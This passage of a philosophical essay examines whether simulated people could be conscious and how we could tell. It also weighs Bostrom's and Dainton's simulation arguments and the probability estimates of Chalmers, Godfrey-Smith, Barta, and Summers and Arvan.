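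Active and passive subjects differ in how their decisions come about. If a computer follows fixed rules, everything either kind of subject does follows from the program and its starting state. But suppose the fan's team has 48 points and scores 3 more. In an active simulation, she thinks "51" because she has added the numbers. In a passive one, the program puts "51" in her mind because it comes next in the script, and would have done so even if she had just been thinking of 60. It would seem to her that she was working out the score, but she wouldn't be. Such a stream of experience could hardly count as her own thinking, however natural it felt.

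A passive S-simulation would also be like a replayed recording, since its states wouldn't cause one another. So functionalists, who have the most reason to believe in S-simulations, have good reason to doubt that a completely scripted one would be conscious. A passive H-simulation has less of this problem, because living neurons would produce the experience even if a machine controlled when they fired.

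Programmers could still get particular choices without writing every thought. They might run a thousand simulations of the fan deciding whether to buy a hot dog, each with slightly different random noise in her neurons, and continue only one in which she buys it. Every thought in that run would have its normal causes, so the decision seems to be hers, even though the programmers picked which version of her would continue. But if simulations are conscious, the discarded runs had subjects too, and the programmers would have ended as many as 999 other streams of consciousness.

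In 2002 Dainton also argued that a passive simulation can't be truly communal. If a script determines what everyone thinks and does, nobody's actions affect anyone else, and the subjects are having coordinated hallucinations. His later definition of Type-1 simulations describes a shared virtual world, but allows that in some simulations the program determines everyone's choices. This is consistent with his earlier argument only if programmers merely influence choices, by methods like the one with the hot dog, rather than scripting every thought.

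### How could anyone tell?

An accurately simulated person would say she was conscious whether or not she was, as would a volunteer with chips in place of neurons. As Chalmers says, we have no "consciousness meter" to tell us which is true. Her reports could still help programmers find mistakes in the copy. If she said that the left half of the court was missing, for example, they would have good reason to check her simulated visual cortex.

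What she says about her experience would still be better evidence than what a language model says. A language model can learn to describe experience by imitating what people have written, whereas a simulated person would describe hers because of the same pattern of events that leads us to describe ours. A commenter on a forum post of Mogensen's paper goes further, arguing that introspection can detect only causal details that a brain and its simulation share. If so, introspection gives you no better reason to believe in your own consciousness than it gives the simulated person to believe in hers.

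The commenter sees this as a reason to favour illusionism, the view that experience only seems to have special felt qualities. Someone who is sure they have such experience can reply that they know about it by having it, rather than by inferring it from what they are inclined to say. But they must then accept that a simulated person without experience would give the same reply for the same causal reasons. This makes it uncomfortable to dismiss the simulated person's reports, though it doesn't show that they are true.

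Researchers could learn something about the structure of a simulated subject's experience by asking her to compare hundreds of pairs of colours, sounds and smells. If she found purple closer to green than to blue, her experience, if she had any, would probably differ from ours in structure. If all her comparisons matched ours, that would count against some kinds of fragmentary experience, such as a missing range of colours. A match couldn't show whether her red was our red, because a subject with different qualities in the same structure would give the same answers. Nor could it show that one subject was having all the experiences, since the answers would match ours even if there were only scattered fragments of experience.

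A test based on a theory of consciousness doesn't have to rely on what a simulated subject says, but researchers first have to decide whether to examine her simulated brain or the computer's circuits. They could apply a simulated magnetic pulse to her simulated cortex and calculate the complexity index doctors use for unresponsive patients. If the copy were accurate, the score would match a human's, so they would learn only that the copy was accurate. Measuring the circuits instead wouldn't help much, because the index's cutoff is based on measurements of human brains. Supporters of integrated information theory would want to examine the circuits, while workspace theorists would want to examine the simulated brain. Seth would look for self-maintenance and wouldn't find it in either.

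Someone who is unsure which theory is right can combine their verdicts:

P(conscious) = P(T₁) × P(conscious given T₁) + P(T₂) × P(conscious given T₂) + …

Here each T is a theory, and the theories must cover all the possibilities without overlapping. Suppose you give a 50% probability to theories on which the simulation is 90% likely to be conscious, and 50% to theories on which it can't be. Your overall probability that it's conscious is then 45%. The calculation keeps your opinions consistent. Examining the computer might change the 90% by showing how well it meets those theories' requirements, but it wouldn't show whether the 50% was right.

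## Could we be simulated subjects ourselves?

An accurately simulated person would describe their experience just as you describe yours, so nothing you could say about your experience would show that you aren't one. In 2003 Bostrom argued that there may be a good chance that you are. He imagined posthuman civilisations, which have most of the technology that the laws of nature allow, and ancestor-simulations, in which they simulate people who lived before them. In a passage that Dainton quotes, he estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in less than a ten-millionth of a second. A civilisation that wanted ancestor-simulations could therefore run enormous numbers of them, and Bostrom concluded that at least one of these claims is true:

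1. Almost no civilisations like ours become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, set out the formula behind this conclusion:

f_sim = (f_p × f_I × N) / (f_p × f_I × N + 1)

Here f_sim is the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations, f_p is the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of those that are interested in ancestor-simulations, and N is the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The 1 stands for each civilisation's real history. Suppose only 1% of civilisations become posthuman, only 1% of those are interested, and those interested run a million simulations each. Then f_p × f_I × N is 100, so 100 out of every 101 people with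 experiences like ours live in simulations. If you had no other evidence about which group you were in, Bostrom would say you should be about 99% confident that you live in a simulation.

The formula counts only beings that have experiences, so Bostrom needs substrate independence. He assumed that a computer would produce experience if it copied a brain's computations in enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse. We could make this assumption explicit by multiplying N by a number c, which is 1 if simulated people are conscious and 0 if they aren't. If c is 0, then f_sim is 0 however many simulations anyone runs.

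In 2002 Dainton, who had seen the argument before its publication, pointed out that someone who denies that computers can be conscious can reject all three of Bostrom's claims. They can expect our descendants to run billions of ancestor-simulations and still be sure that they aren't in one, because they are conscious and, in their view, the simulations aren't. This adds a fourth option but doesn't refute Bostrom, who had openly assumed that computers can be conscious. *The real advantages of the simulation solution* (Crummett 2020) makes that assumption an explicit condition of the argument. Chalmers now concludes only that either we are probably simulated or there is a "sim blocker", something that prevents large numbers of conscious simulations. One possible sim blocker is that conscious simulations are impossible.

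### Fifty simulated days for every real one

Dainton also gave a version of the argument that doesn't need conscious computers. It uses H-simulations, in which a machine or a drug controls what a living brain experiences. Few people would want to spend much of their lives in one, so he counts days instead of lives. About six billion people were alive in 2002, so the number of days of real experience that year was:

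6 × 10^9 × 365 ≈ 2 × 10^12

Now suppose that H-simulations eventually become common, and that from then on everyone spends one day of their life as an ordinary person in 2002, with false memories to match. If humanity lasts another 10,000 generations, with an average of ten billion people in each, the number of simulated days is:

10^4 × 10^10 = 10^14

There would then be about fifty simulated days for every real one, so someone who seemed to be living in 2002 would have only about a one in fifty chance of really living then. In a larger version, Dainton imagines a million generations of a hundred billion people. Even if only one person in a thousand took the trip, the ratio would still be about fifty to one.

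If Bostrom is right, you may have been software all your life, whereas Dainton's argument implies that you may be a person of the distant future, with a brain of your own, on a simulated trip that will end tonight, when you will remember who you are. All of the 10^14 days Dainton counts take place in living brains, so his count doesn't depend on computational functionalism. Searle, Seth and most dualists could therefore accept that these tourists would be conscious.

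Godfrey-Smith thinks that brain-based simulations would take too many resources to exist in large numbers, because the brains would need to be fed. This is a good objection to scenarios with warehouses of captive brains, as in *The Matrix*, but it has little force against Dainton's tourists, who use their own brains and would need food whether or not they entered a simulation.

Dainton needs other assumptions instead. The technology would have to replace a person's memories and sense of who they are for a whole day, which is far beyond what we can do. Humanity would have to last about another 250,000 years, at 25 years to a generation. A great many people would also have to visit the same year. If everyone took one trip but the trips were spread evenly over 500 years, there would be only about one simulated day of 2002 for every ten real ones, and the chance that you were in a simulated day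 would be less than 10%.

Dainton suspects that our period would be unusually popular, because people in the early twenty-first century are among the first to realise that they might be living in a simulation, and our descendants might want to know how that felt. This seems a weak reason to expect 10^14 visits. But the larger version doesn't depend on our period being popular. If everyone took a trip and spread their trips over 500 years, there would still be about a hundred simulated days of 2002 for every real one. So the count depends much more on how many people will ever live than on how popular 2002 is.

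Some philosophers think we have a general reason to doubt that so many people will ever live. According to the doomsday argument, if humanity had a vast future, we would be among the very first people to exist, which would be surprising, so we should expect humanity to die out fairly soon. Dainton replies that anyone who expects a vast future should also think they are probably living in it, on a trip to the past, in which case they aren't early at all. This reply helps only people who already find a long future likely and expect it to contain many of these trips.

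### Who would want a day like this?

Summers and Arvan argue that if either of two theories of consciousness is true, brain-based simulations may be the only kind we could be living in. Panpsychism holds that experience, or some ingredient of it, is a basic feature of matter. Panqualityism holds that qualities such as redness exist throughout the physical world, even where nobody is experiencing them.

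They suggest that to have experiences like ours, a brain may need to combine these basic features in an analogue way, using physical quantities that vary continuously. A digital simulation of a mercury thermometer, for example, stores numbers for the mercury's expansion, but nothing in it expands. They cite evidence that the brain works partly this way. The size of a nerve impulse can change its effect, for instance, and neurons can influence one another at a distance through electric fields. A digital simulation of a brain might therefore have only incoherent experience, or none. An analogue machine that reproduced everything relevant might have to be an actual brain.

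The step from these theories to analogue brains is weak. A computer is made of matter too, so a panpsychist should expect its particles to have the same basic features as a brain's. Summers and Arvan don't show that only continuous quantities could combine those features into a single subject, which is the difficult part to explain. They don't claim to know that either theory is true, or that its truth would rule out substrate independence. But many people have other reasons to doubt that computers can be conscious, and for them, too, the only simulations we could be living in are brain-based.

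Summers and Arvan think it very unlikely that we are in a simulation built as a game. People who play video games mostly want magic, superpowers and exciting stories, but our lives contain a lot of boredom, illness and grief. A civilisation that had survived long enough to build such simulations would probably be too decent to force people into lives like ours. Players can also leave a game they dislike, whereas we have no obvious way to leave this world except by dying.

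These are good reasons to doubt that anyone would choose a whole life like ours, but they matter much less for a single day. Dainton's trips end by themselves, and each person needs to take only one, which could be a compulsory history lesson. The reasons still apply to some days. Hardly anyone would spend their one day in 2002 watching their child die, so a person having a day like that has less reason than most to suspect a simulation. Dainton makes the corresponding point that people with especially interesting lives have more reason than most to suspect one.

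A brain-based simulation could also be lonelier than one of Bostrom's. If computers can't be conscious and you were the only visitor, the people you met would have no experiences. Summers and Arvan point out that many of your most important beliefs would then be false. You would avoid this only if everyone you met was another visitor.

### Does being conscious show that you aren't simulated?

If S-simulations can't be conscious, then you can't be in one, because you are conscious. *Zombies in the Basement?* (Barta, 2024) quotes Chalmers making this point in *Reality+* (2022). Your consciousness is no evidence either way if S-simulations can be conscious, because you would expect to be conscious whether or not you were in one. Chalmers thinks it is no evidence, because he accepts substrate independence. On anyone's view, being conscious is no evidence against being in an H-simulation.

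People who are unsure whether computers can be conscious have to be more careful. Suppose you know that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by 99 to 1, and you think there is a 50% chance that the simulated ones are conscious. The straightforward calculation gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.99, or about 50%, that you live in a simulation.

Bostrom's formula compares only beings that have experiences. It would be a mistake to treat yourself instead as someone picked at random from a group that may consist mostly of things with no experience. On that assumption, if only unsimulated people were conscious, then only one person in a hundred would be, and you would have been very lucky to be that person. Your own consciousness would therefore seem to be strong evidence that simulated people are conscious too, and the probability that you live in a simulation would rise to about 98%. This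 reasoning can't be right, because it would let us become almost certain that computers were conscious just by learning that they were running enough brain models.

Barta agrees with Chalmers that being conscious is no evidence for or against our being simulated, but argues for this without assuming substrate independence. If it is possible that only unsimulated brains can be conscious, he says, it is also possible that only simulated ones can. The underlying reality might contain people who behave as we do and feel nothing, while their simulations have experiences. In that case, our consciousness would prove that we were simulated. Barta sees no reason to prefer one possibility to the other, so he thinks they cancel out.

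He also considers the stranger idea that consciousness arises only from the relation between a simulation and the reality that runs it. If simulations can contain further simulations, consciousness might be a sign of being at a particular level, depending on which relations count. He thinks these possibilities cancel out as well.

Barta's argument exposes a problem for biological naturalists, who often say that we know from our own case that neurons support consciousness. We know this only if we really have neurons, so using it to show that we aren't simulated would be circular. But being able to describe two opposite possibilities doesn't make them equally likely. Seth and Godfrey-Smith have given reasons, however incomplete, to connect experience with metabolism or electrical oscillations. Barta gives no comparable reason to think that a program would have experiences that the brain it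 copied lacked. Someone who gives a 20% probability to the view that only unsimulated brains can be conscious, and 1% to the view that only simulated ones can, should still treat their own consciousness as some evidence that they aren't simulated.

### Is a 1% chance the least we should accept?

Godfrey-Smith doesn't take seriously the possibility that we live in a simulation. He doesn't think our ordinary picture of the world, including what intelligent beings are likely to want, predicts huge numbers of simulated minds, as the simulation argument requires. Simulators doing research could study something much smaller than a whole world, and simulating a world with as much suffering as ours for entertainment would be sadistic. If we reply that nobody knows why simulators might do it, we are no longer relying on that picture, only on the thought that something strange might be going on. His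 biological view of consciousness also makes him doubt that software could have experiences like ours.

He also worries that if you seriously suspect you are in a simulation, you should suspect that someone made up your memories and background knowledge, including whatever you used to work out what simulators would want. Chalmers replies that life in an ordinary simulation needn't be deceptive in this way. Your memories would be of things that really happened in the virtual world, and your science would describe that world correctly.

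This reply works well for people who have spent their whole lives in a simulation, but not for Dainton's tourists, whose memories of yesterday are false by design. The tourists would still know roughly how many people were alive in 2002, because the trip imitates the real 2002, so they could do Dainton's sum. But they couldn't test the result by waiting to see whether they woke up in the future, because someone who remembered waiting in vain every night for a year might have received all those memories this morning.

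On motives, Chalmers says that people would create simulated universes for the same reasons that they run simulations now, such as science, engineering and prediction. They might simulate universes with different laws, for example, to learn what kinds of universe are possible. He accepts that ethics, cost or lack of interest might stop them. But he thinks that even Godfrey-Smith should give at least a 10% probability to conscious humanlike simulations being possible, and another 10% to somebody creating large numbers of them:

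0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

That leaves a 1% probability that most humanlike beings are simulated, which Chalmers considers high enough to take seriously. Godfrey-Smith later gave the same 10% to humanlike experience in a simulation. The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Conscious humanlike simulations are possible | If they are possible, somebody makes them in large numbers | Most humanlike beings are simulated |
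|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0% | Any | 0% |

The 25% in the second row happens to match the probability that, according to Godfrey-Smith, Chalmers gives to our living in some such scenario.

Chalmers says he is assuming that the two claims are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely. But as he words them, they can't be. If somebody will create many *conscious* simulations, then conscious simulations must be possible, so a 10% probability that somebody will create them would already be the final answer. The multiplication makes sense only if the second number is the probability that somebody would make conscious simulations in large numbers if they could, as in the table.

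That number might depend heavily on what the simulators knew. If they knew that simulated people could suffer, they might refuse to create them, and the 10% might fall to 1%. If they instead wanted as many people as possible to exist, it might rise to 40%. The final probability would then be between 0.1% and 4%. Dainton doubts that ethics would stop everyone, since most people are glad to have lived and a simulated history would contain happiness as well as misery. He adds that a ban would have to last indefinitely, and nobody could be sure that it would.

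Other sim blockers would lower the figure further. For example, if there were only a 50% chance that any civilisation survived long enough to build the simulations, the figure would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

Someone certain that computers can't be conscious gets zero from this calculation, but not necessarily from Dainton's count. If they thought there was a 10% chance that technology would someday supply a complete false day, and a 10% chance that people would then take enough trips to reach fifty to one, they would also get a probability of about 1%. They could reasonably choose much lower numbers, since nobody has evidence about what people will do for fun in 100,000 years.

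A 1% chance that we are simulated would give most of us little reason to live differently. Dainton says we would also need to know what kind of simulation we were in and what its makers wanted. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people who might be simulated should be entertaining, care less about others and keep any famous people around them happy. Dainton suspects that anyone who tried to follow all this advice would become so obnoxious that the simulators would get rid of them sooner.

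The possibility that we are simulated matters more to people who believe in a good God. Dainton suggests that natural evil could be the fault of whoever chose our world's settings. God might then allow it for the same reason he allows other wrongs that free people commit. Dainton thinks this is more plausible than blaming demons, since science leaves little room for them to interfere with nature. Crummett replies that demons might have shaped the laws of nature rather than interfered with them. But he agrees that the simulation solution has advantages, partly because a struggle between angels and demons would be unlikely to produce laws so precisely suited to life.
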